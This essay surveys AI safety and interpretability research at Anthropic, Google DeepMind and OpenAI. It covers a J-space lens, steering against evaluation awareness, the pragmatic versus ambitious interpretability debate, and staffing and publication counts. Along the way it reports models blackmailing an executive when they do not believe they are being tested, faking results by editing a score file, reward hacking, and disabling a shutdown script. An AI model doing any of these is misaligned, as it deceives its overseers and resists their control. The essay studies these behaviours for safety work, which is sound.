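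They tried the lens on several safety problems. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed a set of patterns related to tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 percent to 3 percent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

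This supports the first reading of the earlier steering result, since a different way of suppressing evaluation awareness also revealed bad behaviour. The support is limited because removing these patterns could have side effects too, but the fall in explicit mentions of a test suggests that the intervention at least reduced evaluation awareness.

The researchers also used the lens on cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the false numbers. An auditor could have caught this from the edit alone, but the lens added evidence that the model represented the act as deceptive. The lens was more useful on the reward-hacking models from the first project. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly"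 appeared in the lens as those models began to answer, but hardly ever appeared for a normal model. The words already appeared after the models were trained on invented documents, before any reinforcement learning.

The last application was a new kind of training. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and used principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude to train what it should say in reply. They didn't train its behaviour in the tasks. Even so, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test about made-up software bugs, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 in a set of role-play scenarios. When they removed the ethics-related patterns from the J-space, the first score rose to 0.22 and the second to 0.23. The theory had predicted that changing what a model is ready to say would change how it reasons, so the result is good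 evidence for the theory, and the training is a possible tool. But the experiment used a small model, and it doesn't show that Anthropic trains its products this way.

The lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token, no one can interpret some of its readings, and the researchers can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. Others have still taken it up quickly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a release of the code and reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had replicated some findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the lens its own section. These examples show uptake by researchers, which is easier to document than use in release decisions.

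Judging by the paper's opening pages, the project looks close to Bohr's quadrant, because the researchers start from conscious access in people and spend most of their experiments testing a theory. They also measured how removing the J-space changes the way a model describes experience, which no release audit requires. But they planned for audits too, and tested the lens on them. That puts the programme as a whole in Pasteur's quadrant, with some experiments in Bohr's. In Brooks's terms, Anthropic could make the strategic choice to fund the field because it needs to inspect its models, while the scientists made tactical choices to pursue questions that interested them.

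### What access to models and records contributed

The steering project is the best support for Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been released and its weights were private, so nobody outside Anthropic could have steered it in time for the audit without the company's help. Google DeepMind's researchers also say that a model with such strong evaluation awareness was critical. Other researchers can train an open model to behave differently in tests, but a trait they trained in deliberately may work differently from one that arose in ordinary training.

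The case is weaker for reward hacking. Betley and colleagues, most of them outside the large companies, had already found in early 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Jose and Stastny later showed that misbehavior also spread from reward hacking, using a public model and their own tasks. Anthropic's access added evidence from tasks that a company actually uses in training. Gurnee and colleagues also needed Anthropic's saved copies of the model from each stage of training to see that the signs of deception came before the reinforcement learning.

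The classifiers depended on a different kind of access, to a model in commercial use. Anyone can build a filter and test it on invented questions, but only the company could measure how often it refused real requests from Claude's users. The probe also has to read a model's activations while the model serves customers. A university could have invented the design, but it would have had trouble showing that the drawbacks were small enough for a business to accept.

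The global workspace project needed the least access for its main finding, since the lens works on any model whose weights are available. The applications relied more on private material. The researchers took cases from internal audits, compared Claude with the version from before its final training, and drew 10,000 prompts from production reinforcement learning. Outsiders also contributed. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the work, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing while they discussed it with Lindsey, partly in response to their queries.

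The argument from privileged access is strong when a safety question concerns a particular unreleased model or the behaviour of real users, and fairly weak when it concerns how models in general learn or represent things. Even where the argument is strong, it supports giving researchers access rather than employing them, because a company could let an outside researcher use the same models and records.

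Private access also makes results harder to check. Outsiders could repeat the main experiments on reward hacking and the J-space with public models, and when they repeated the reward hacking experiments, they found a disagreement about the remedy that Anthropic's own report could not have revealed. No outsider can rerun the steering of Sonnet 4.5 with better controls unless Anthropic provides the weights, so only the company can settle whether the steering caused the 8 percent.

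## Task-driven and understanding-driven interpretability research

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind took the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a sign that the whole field could do useful work with simple methods and partial understanding. In December 2025, the team announced in its essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and now worked directly on safety problems. A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal the team had given up.

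The two programmes are called pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Pragmatic researchers start from a safety problem, try the simplest methods first and judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. Ambitious researchers aim for a full account of how neural networks compute. Both groups want their research to make AI safer, but they disagree about how much understanding that requires and how to tell whether they are making progress.

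### Google DeepMind's procedure

A focused project, in the team's terms, begins with a theory of change, which explains how the work could help things go well when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The researchers then pick one problem that this theory depends on as their North Star, an intermediate goal that is smaller than the whole problem of safety but still worth reaching. A North Star usually concerns future models, so they also need a proxy task they can attempt on a current one. For evaluation awareness, the North Star was to stop models acting differently in tests, and the proxy task was to suppress that behaviour in a model that already showed it.

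A project the team supervised, by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, shows the steps more fully. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as signs that let a capable model detect that it is in training. The North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. In the proxy task, every training example carried a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several methods failed. The one that worked blocked the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concepts. It could also prevent misbehaviour from spreading as it did in the reward-hacking experiments.

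The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. Many tasks fail this test. For example, a lie detector that catches only a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss all models that lie more carefully. The team has a similar concern about an exercise it admires, in which researchers searched for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The researchers could also search a dataset that included some of the documents used to implant the goal, and some of the winning solutions amounted to a clever document search. The team doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal.

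Once researchers have a task, they should try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before they invent new methods. The team calls this approach minimalism and illustrates it with a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When they added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without looking at its activations.

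Stopping there saved a lot of work, but it also limited what the team learned. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers had found a good explanation of one model's behaviour, but it didn't cover the Codex models. They can only guess why those models resisted, because they can't inspect them.

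The procedure allows exploratory projects, which start in what the team calls a robustly useful setting, such as a model that reasons at length or one that actually cheats. The researchers follow whatever interests them for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should drop the project or set one more deadline. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

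Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked this way when they compared a model before and after it was trained to reason at length. The two versions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the later version went back over its work. Given the word "Wait", the earlier version could continue fairly well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but was poor at identifying when to do so. To check, the researchers had the earlier version write the answers and used the later one only to signal when to backtrack. This combination recovered a substantial part of the later version's performance.

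### Why reconstruction error misled the team

The team's emphasis on proxy tasks comes largely from its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. A neural network represents many more concepts than it has activations at any one layer, so a single activation plays a part in many concepts and means little alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a much longer list *f*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from *f*:

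*f = ReLU(W₁·x + b₁)*

*x̂ = W₂·f + b₂*

*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimise the loss. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the gap between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part penalises every nonzero entry of *f*, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Researchers hoped that each entry would then match one concept that a person could recognise from the texts that activate the entry.

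The team judged its autoencoders by their reconstruction error for a given number of active entries. Perfect reconstruction would have been a wonderful result, but nobody expected it, and nobody knew how useful a slightly lower error would be. An autoencoder could also reconstruct nearly all the variation in a model's activations and still lose the part an auditor needs, because the J-space that Gurnee and colleagues later described holds only a small share of that variation. Larger autoencoders found new concepts in what smaller ones had left out, so the error contained more than noise.

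Results on proxy tasks were clearer. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable concepts would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. A fault listed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) may be one reason. The pressure towards sparsity can make an autoencoder learn classifiers with "holes", so its entry for a concept doesn't activate on some clear examples of that concept. Autoencoders did no better on evaluation awareness than a direction taken from a single pair of prompts.

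Autoencoders were much better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to discover that models keep track of which people and places they know facts about. The team therefore made autoencoders a lower priority without calling them useless. Its account also shows a weakness of proxy tasks, because a task set in advance tests for something researchers already have in mind, and autoencoders worked best when researchers had nothing specific in mind.

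### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that full understanding would do for AI what a debugger does for ordinary programs. Without a debugger, programmers often add lines that print values, and each run gives them a few more, possibly misleading, clues. With one, they can pause the program, look at its internal state and notice several false assumptions at once. Full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is well-behaved or that it is only pretending to be.

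He also expects AGI to be very different from present models, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to show warning signs before it fails, if its makers know why it works. He compares developing a method without that understanding to changing settings in broken software until the fault goes away.

Gao's evidence of progress is about circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one behaviour. In 2022 researchers traced the circuit that a small language model uses for indirect object identification, such as continuing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, or over 1,500 in all. The researchers didn't try to explain the layers between the heads, which process each word separately.

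Gao's team at OpenAI trained new models with far fewer connections, to limit how widely each behaviour could spread across the network. He reports that half a dozen channels and neurons can now account for behaviours about as complex as the 2022 one, and that a person can often understand the whole circuit within a day.

Gao's team also used a stricter test of whether a circuit is sufficient. In such tests, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with average values and see whether the behaviour remains. The 2022 study averaged over sentences of the same type as the task. Those averages keep what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the parts outside the circuit may still contribute to the behaviour. Gao's team averaged over general training text, which removes that contribution.

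The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the networks differ as well as the methods. OpenAI built its models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers had to work with an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that his methods can be extended to existing models. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that networks designed to be interpretable will become efficient enough to compete with frontier models, and Gao agrees that his present method can't scale that far. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to learn from it how to build the next one.

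He proposes two kinds of measurement to guide this work. The first tests the quality of an explanation. Researchers describe in words when some part of the model is active, use the description to predict that part's activity on new text, and replace the real values with the predictions. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before. The second tests a circuit with causal scrubbing. Researchers swap activations between inputs that their explanation treats as equivalent, and the model's behaviour should stay the same.

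These tests are harder to pass than reconstruction error because they check a claim about what the model is doing. But if a description preserves 80 percent of a model's performance, researchers still don't know whether the other 20 percent contains anything dangerous, which is also a problem with reconstruction error.

Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so the field has to start with weaker tests and tighten them over time. He takes the zeros as proof that there is plenty left to measure. They could equally mean that the goal is out of reach, since early techniques would score zero in either case. He also thinks researchers lack an incentive to use stricter tests, because repeating an old result under a stricter test is harder but doesn't make the paper look more exciting. He proposes that the field give much more credit for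 rigour.

### Whether anyone needs a complete account

A commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding of a model is unattainable. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the model, it is impossible because the model has absorbed more detail about the world than a human mind can hold. If the person only has to answer one question at a time and can take as long as necessary, a complete answer still requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn it, so the person has to account for all the detail anyway. The remaining option is an answer that is well supported but not proven. The commenter thinks even this is difficult, partly because networks often repair themselves when researchers disable a component, which hides what the component did. The commenter also asks why ambitious researchers shouldn't call their work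 pragmatic if they will settle for well-supported answers.

This objection is weaker against Gao's debugger than against the goal of complete understanding. Programmers rarely understand a whole program, but a debugger still helps them because they can inspect whichever part looks suspicious. Gao grants that full understanding might be impossible and defends the research as a large bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded. The commenter also likes most of the projects on Gao's list and expects many to stay useful as AI changes.

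Auditors need a complete search to conclude that a model contains no deceptive plan, whereas they can find one such plan with a method that works once, in the right place. The 2023 essay *fundamental vs applied mechanistic interpretability research* made this point, noting that existing methods find the representations researchers look for but can't list all the others. The comment *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* similarly suggests that ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what pragmatic work could offer that would change the situation as much.

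Guarantees are therefore the strongest reason to want full understanding, but if the unattainability argument is right, they are also the hardest to get. A company will probably have to decide about a release using weaker evidence, such as results from several imperfect methods that fail in different ways.

Another commenter gave a reason for deeper understanding that doesn't need a guarantee. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, they may teach it to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. Developers who understood where the deception came from could try to remove the cause. This is plausible, but it depends on researchers being able to find the causes with only partial understanding, before frontier models change too much.

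Some researchers also question what a complete account of a network would be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sides with those who doubt the search for one true algorithm inside a network, and it treats explanations as useful models that let people predict and control a system. Gao's tests would still apply under this view, because both check predictions about what happens when someone alters the network.

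### Curiosity and deadlines

Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the objection that its procedure favours quick wins, and says it "might be true" that basic science produces rarer but much larger successes. Its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be, but agree that some of the field should do it. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. They think curiosity-driven work already attracts too many people, because researchers enjoy it, and that most of their field still favours it.

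There is little evidence to check this with. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Whether that is too few depends on how many work on the alternatives and how much they find. The team says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

A commenter under the team's essay, whom others address as Richard, objected to starting from a theory of change. He thinks it steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them, and he doubts they would have done better by considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. When challenged, he distinguished engineering, which may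 reduce the risk from AI, from science, which would explain something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution will work, and he wants more of the science. One reply was that nearly all progress comes from small steps. Another was that open-ended curiosity also helped create powerful AI, and so helped create the problem.

Bell Labs is a partial counterexample to Richard's claim. Mervin Kelly's plan to replace the vacuum tube was a theory of change, and it still led to fundamental physics. But the plan guided only the choice of field, so Richard's objection applies more strongly to a theory of change for each experiment than to one for a whole group.

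Bardeen and Brattain spent eighteen months on surface states, but they might well have passed the team's test at the two-week limit. For a project that aims at understanding, the team accepts any clear prediction that the researchers can check, such as what will happen if they change part of the model. Bardeen's theory made such predictions from the start. The rule would have been more dangerous in the five months before the theory, when the group had a failed amplifier and no explanation.

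Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5, works with looser rules. By Google DeepMind's account, his team takes an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries everything until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help before then. Christina Lu led one project under his supervision that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two and came across a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This gave them their first definite task, which was to test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate.

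The steering of Sonnet 4.5 also began with curiosity. Someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, and it turned out to blackmail people more often. That origin weakens the case for putting the project in Edison's quadrant and makes it a little awkward as the opening example of a task-driven method. The project also shows why Lindsey is wary of setting a target too early. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning the test without leading to blackmail. Researchers who kept trying directions until one produced bad behaviour might simply have selected a direction that causes it.

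Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey can relax the guardrails because his researchers have unusually good judgement and are among the first to examine each new frontier model. Almost anything they try on such unexplored models may turn up something interesting. The team doesn't expect this to hold for many readers of its essay. If the team is right, researchers inside an AI company can follow their curiosity more freely than those at a university, the opposite of what Vannevar Bush expected of industry.

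The team also denies that it adopted this strategy to prove itself useful to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy and notes that people outside the companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a similar approach. The outside support is better evidence than the denial, because those researchers don't depend on Google. Gao reached the opposite conclusion while working for a competitor under similar commercial pressure, which also supports the team's account. But Bell's physicists felt free too, even though AT&T had set their boundaries when it decided whom to hire. A team can sincerely believe it has autonomy without knowing which projects its employer would have refused to fund.

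### Use-inspired basic research as a synthesis

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies Stokes's ideas to this dispute. Its abstract compares the argument between pragmatic and ambitious researchers to the older one over basic and applied science. It proposes that both groups start from practical problems and try to understand the underlying phenomena deeply. The aim is to find solutions that work beyond the cases tested, and to know where they should work and where they shouldn't.

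Use-inspired basic research is partly a new name for what the two sides already do. Venhoff and Arcuschin, working under Google DeepMind's rules, chose a setting that matters for safety and wanted to know what a model learns when it learns to reason, so their work qualifies by Stokes's two questions. Gao's work qualifies too, because he chose his subject to help alignment methods keep working and he wants complete understanding. Both sides could accept the label and still disagree about small models, the two-week limit and whether a score for faithful circuits means anything without a task, because Stokes's table sorts research by its aims and these disagreements are about method.

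Requiring researchers to know where a solution works goes further than method minimalism. The shutdown study would not meet this standard, since a clearer instruction fixed the problem in Gemini but nobody could say in advance whether it would fix another company's model. Inoculation prompting would not meet it either, because it works in some experiments and not in others for reasons researchers haven't established. A team that accepted the standard would keep studying a fix after it had worked. Gao's research would change in the opposite direction, towards circuits for behaviours that worry an auditor.

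The abstract also claims that researchers on both sides would innovate faster if they moved in this direction. The closest evidence is the study of ARPA-E awards, which can't separate the effect of the researchers' aims from that of the agency's project management.

Barez and colleagues suggest another synthesis, which is to design networks that are easier to understand in the first place. To reach the ambitious goal, engineers change how they build the model, as OpenAI did with its sparse models. According to the survey, though, such work may turn out to be a separate kind of engineering, in which readability is one more quantity to optimise.

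### Two goals and one scoreboard

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by Yogesh, raises an objection to any plan to pursue understanding and use together. Research can succeed by teaching people something about a model or by improving a safety measurement, and Yogesh expects the second to crowd out the first because measured gains are easy to see. Researchers who work with a model's internals also spend extra time and computing power, yet still have to beat simple methods that don't use the internals. Projects therefore survive by beating those methods, regardless of what they explain.

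The essay's examples include Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, which use a language model to translate another model's activations into ordinary sentences. An auditor can read these sentences easily but can't tell which part of an activation produced which part of a sentence, and the translator may describe thoughts that aren't there. On this view, the method could fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool. That seems too harsh if auditors treat each sentence as a guess and test it by altering the model, but it is a fair warning to anyone who would accept the sentences without testing them.

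Yogesh has rediscovered something close to the perverse law that Bowman's committee stated in 1945. He advises researchers to commit to one kind of success or the other. But Bell Labs pursued both by having a separate group improve the transistor, so that nobody judged the physicists by how many devices worked. This suggests that combining the two requires protected time and money at least as much as researchers with the right aims.

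Choosing problems carefully would also help. *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* observes that ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing behaviour that people can easily trigger and detect, so methods that look inside the model are unlikely to do better there. They have a better chance when the outputs don't reveal the problem, such as when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. In such cases, the extra work of using a model's internals may achieve something that simple methods can't.

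The opposite worry is that interpretability researchers face too little pressure to be useful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad et al., 2026) argues that the field rewards new methods more than practical results and has no agreed benchmarks to expose methods that don't work. It proposes judging research by how much it helps people outside interpretability make concrete decisions or changes. Its checklist covers whether a method beats standard alternatives such as prompting and further training, holds up when the setting varies, and has its intended effect without damaging the model's other abilities. It also covers whether explanations are useful to their intended users.

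The newer version of Anthropic's safety filter would do well on this checklist, and inoculation prompting would do less well because its replications are mixed. Both verdicts seem right. But under the same standard, Bardeen's theory of surface states would have earned very little credit from March 1946 until the first transistor, about twenty-one months later. Orgad and colleagues say they don't mean to play down exploratory research. Their criteria are safer for judging a programme after several years than for deciding which projects may continue.

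*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), another ICML position paper, starts from the same complaint but recommends almost the opposite. Drawing on recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners, it finds that explanations rarely affect practical work. It blames weak foundations, including vague problem statements, unclear goals for evaluation, and no established way to feed explanations back into a system. Much of this is about use, and a theory of how networks compute would not fix it on its own. A bank, for example, would still have to find out what its loan officers need to know. The paper's "foundations" are therefore closer to Orgad's practical criteria than its title suggests.

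Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, makes a bolder case for theory in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He writes that deep causal theories "always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products", and compares working without them to doing epidemiology without genetics. "Always" is too strong, since people mostly forget the theories that led nowhere. Potts also wants researchers to work on important problems instead of toy problems that only demonstrate a method. Google DeepMind's team lists him among the people who influenced its change of direction.

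Researchers who use proxy tasks also risk deceiving themselves. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that undisciplined pragmatism can mean claiming success on easy proxies without asking whether the result generalises. Researchers on Gao's side run a corresponding risk of continuing to improve their account of a model that nobody needs to audit.

A shared experiment could test both approaches. One group could train the same hidden goal into an ordinary model and a sparse model of similar ability. Other researchers would then have a fixed time to find the goal, some by steering the models and reading their outputs, and others by tracing circuits. To test understanding as well as detection, they would also have to predict which new situations would bring out the goal before anyone ran the models. Google DeepMind's team has said it would welcome a complex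 method from ambitious research if the method verifiably works.

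## Which safety problems a company's needs favour and which they leave out

Researchers can argue over how to do interpretability because their employers already pay for it. Many other safety problems have no team at any AI company, and often nobody decided to leave them out. A problem has to pass several stages before the public learns from a company's work on it, and the company's needs affect every stage.

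### From a fault to a research programme

A company can work on a problem only after someone notices it. Companies hold the logs of what users ask and what models answer, and customers complain when code doesn't run, but few people complain about flattery they enjoy. A fault that only future systems will have doesn't appear in the logs, so a company will notice it only if some of its employees already worry about it.

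Public figures on safety staffing are rough. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives upper limits, ranging from 1 to 5 percent, for the share of staff on safety teams at five large companies. It was compiled from public information only, with about two hours spent on each entry. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* cites a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who found roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The estimates are close, but they may draw on the same public information.

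Both also depend on who counts as safety staff. Company totals include people who do no research, so safety staff probably make up a larger share of researchers than of all employees. The *Shallow Review* estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" do iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by training it on judgements of its output. Most of them prepare models for release. Adding this group would more than double Olson's figure, and whether it belongs there depends on whether making a chatbot helpful counts as safety work.

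The same review estimates that, across the whole field including companies, at least 100 people work on safeguards such as filters, and between 5 and 50 work on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its developer. These ranges are too wide for fine comparisons, but the best-staffed topics are ones that a product needs now.

Researchers also need computing time, which a company could otherwise use to train its next product. Very little public evidence shows how companies divide it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team worked on supervising systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing time.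 This is one departing employee's account, but the team was working on the need that a company is under the least immediate pressure to spend on.

The company then decides what to publish and which teams to keep. Public promises can protect a team whose work has no customers yet, but those promises have weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest companies were loosening key commitments. In the institute's latest safety index, Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The grades cover much more than research, so they are weak evidence about any particular team.

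Small differences at each stage compound. Suppose work on a fault that customers see has an 80 percent chance of getting through each of the five stages, and work on a problem with future systems has a 60 percent chance. About 33 percent of the first kind would reach the public and stay funded, against 8 percent of the second. In this invented example, a fourfold gap can arise without any manager strongly favouring one kind of problem. A count of published papers wouldn't reveal at which stage the rest dropped out.

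### What three companies published from 2022 to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The company had to have posted the paper on its website or employed its first author, and the research had to be able to help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The researchers put each paper in the best-fitting of 11 categories and predicted how the companies' interest in each category would change.

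| Category | Subject | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training on people's judgements, including of work they can't easily check | 31 | Stay well studied |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turning a network's numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | Stay well studied |
| Robustness | Good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stay well studied |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Stay well studied |
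| Power-seeking | Whether models try to gain resources or influence | 3 | Grow somewhat |
| Honest AI | Models that report what they believe | 3 | Grow somewhat |
| Safety by design | Alternatives to present methods, some with mathematical guarantees | 2 | Stay neglected |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Grow somewhat |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to show a fault | 1 | Stay neglected |
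| Multi-agent safety | Dangers from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stay neglected |
| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Grow somewhat |

The first four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. To judge whether this concentration would last, Delaney and colleagues asked how research on each topic would affect a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. These incentives roughly match the first three of the four needs described earlier. The researchers left out the values of employees and founders because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topic and thought money might come to matter more.

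A company sometimes has reasons both for and against working on a safety problem. If the law required explanations of how models work, a company that understands its own models could gain an advantage, but publishing good explanations might encourage lawmakers to require them. Work on power-seeking conflicts more directly with a company's commercial interests. An agent that manages a supply chain has to plan ahead and keep pursuing its objective, and a method that suppresses these behaviours could make the agent worth less.

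Product needs don't easily explain why interpretability ranks second. Delaney and colleagues expected that most customers wouldn't notice it. They thought it might attract good recruits, much as the freedom to do basic research had helped Bell Labs. They also noted that Anthropic produced most of the papers, so the total may partly reflect one company's history and values.

### How the forecasts turned out

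Delaney and colleagues' forecast about model organisms was wrong, at least for published work, but they had good reasons for it. A company that trains a deceptive model may alarm the public, give lawmakers a reason to act and create evidence that it knew about a danger. The model is also usually too simple to teach the company much about improving its products.

Companies have since published a lot of this work. Anthropic's 2025 reward-hacking experiments used a model that researchers had deliberately taught about cheating. The *Shallow Review* also lists an Anthropic paper from that year that tested lie-detection methods on "a diverse suite of dishonest models". Its list for OpenAI includes research on emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues had found with insecure code. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reused the reward-hacking models to test whether their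 lens could detect signs of deception.

The last case suggests that the forecast missed two reasons for companies to create faulty models. First, researchers need a model with a known fault to test whether an auditing tool works, so faulty models became more useful as companies came to depend on audits for their release decisions. Second, reward hacking turned out to be a fault in real products, which gave companies a commercial reason to reproduce it under controlled conditions. An analysis of each topic's direct uses may have missed these reasons because neither has much to do with selling the faulty model itself.

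The forecast did make an exception for Anthropic, which had pioneered the method and might continue against its own incentives. Most of the examples come from Anthropic, but OpenAI's work makes it harder to attribute the change to one company's values.

The forecast about control was more accurate. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, but thought companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. Redwood Research had published the main early paper. By 2025 the *Shallow Review* listed control teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with an Anthropic paper on detecting sabotage by AI agents. Honesty research grew too, with both companies working on lie detection.

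The other two gaps, multi-agent safety and safety by design, seem to remain. The review's lists of the three companies' 2025 work contain little that is clearly about either, but the lists are selective and may omit relevant work.

Delaney and colleagues thought companies might neglect multi-agent safety because blame is hard to assign when several companies' systems interact badly. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, however, all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so no other developer shared the blame. A company that runs many copies of its own model therefore has a clear reason to study how they behave together, even if it still has little reason to study how they interact with a competitor's models.

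### Before and after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) includes research on systems already in use, which Delaney and colleagues left out. It identifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were six leading American ones. A keyword search picked out possible safety papers, and language models then removed false matches and sorted the rest into eight topics.

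Many papers have authors from several institutions, so for most comparisons Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and universities produced 3,578. Safety made up about 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety as a whole.

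Within safety, the companies focused increasingly on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before release. They paid less attention to bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race or sex, and left most of that research to universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, so other researchers were also building heavily on the topics the companies had picked.

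Strauss and colleagues looked for work on harm after release by searching titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few similar subjects. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. They conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, but the small gap suggests that universities neglect them almost as much.

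The search is also a loose measure of safety research. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers were about safety. Many of the rest presumably just used a model in a hospital or bank.

Companies produced about 30 percent of all the papers in the sample, but their share varied by subject. They produced 8 of the 61 papers on misinformation (about 13 percent) and 9 of the 62 on medicine (about 15 percent). On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, they produced 24 of 52 (46 percent). Strauss and colleagues list hallucinations among the research gaps, yet accuracy is the only large subject where companies did much more than their usual share. It is also the subject that paying customers complain about most directly.

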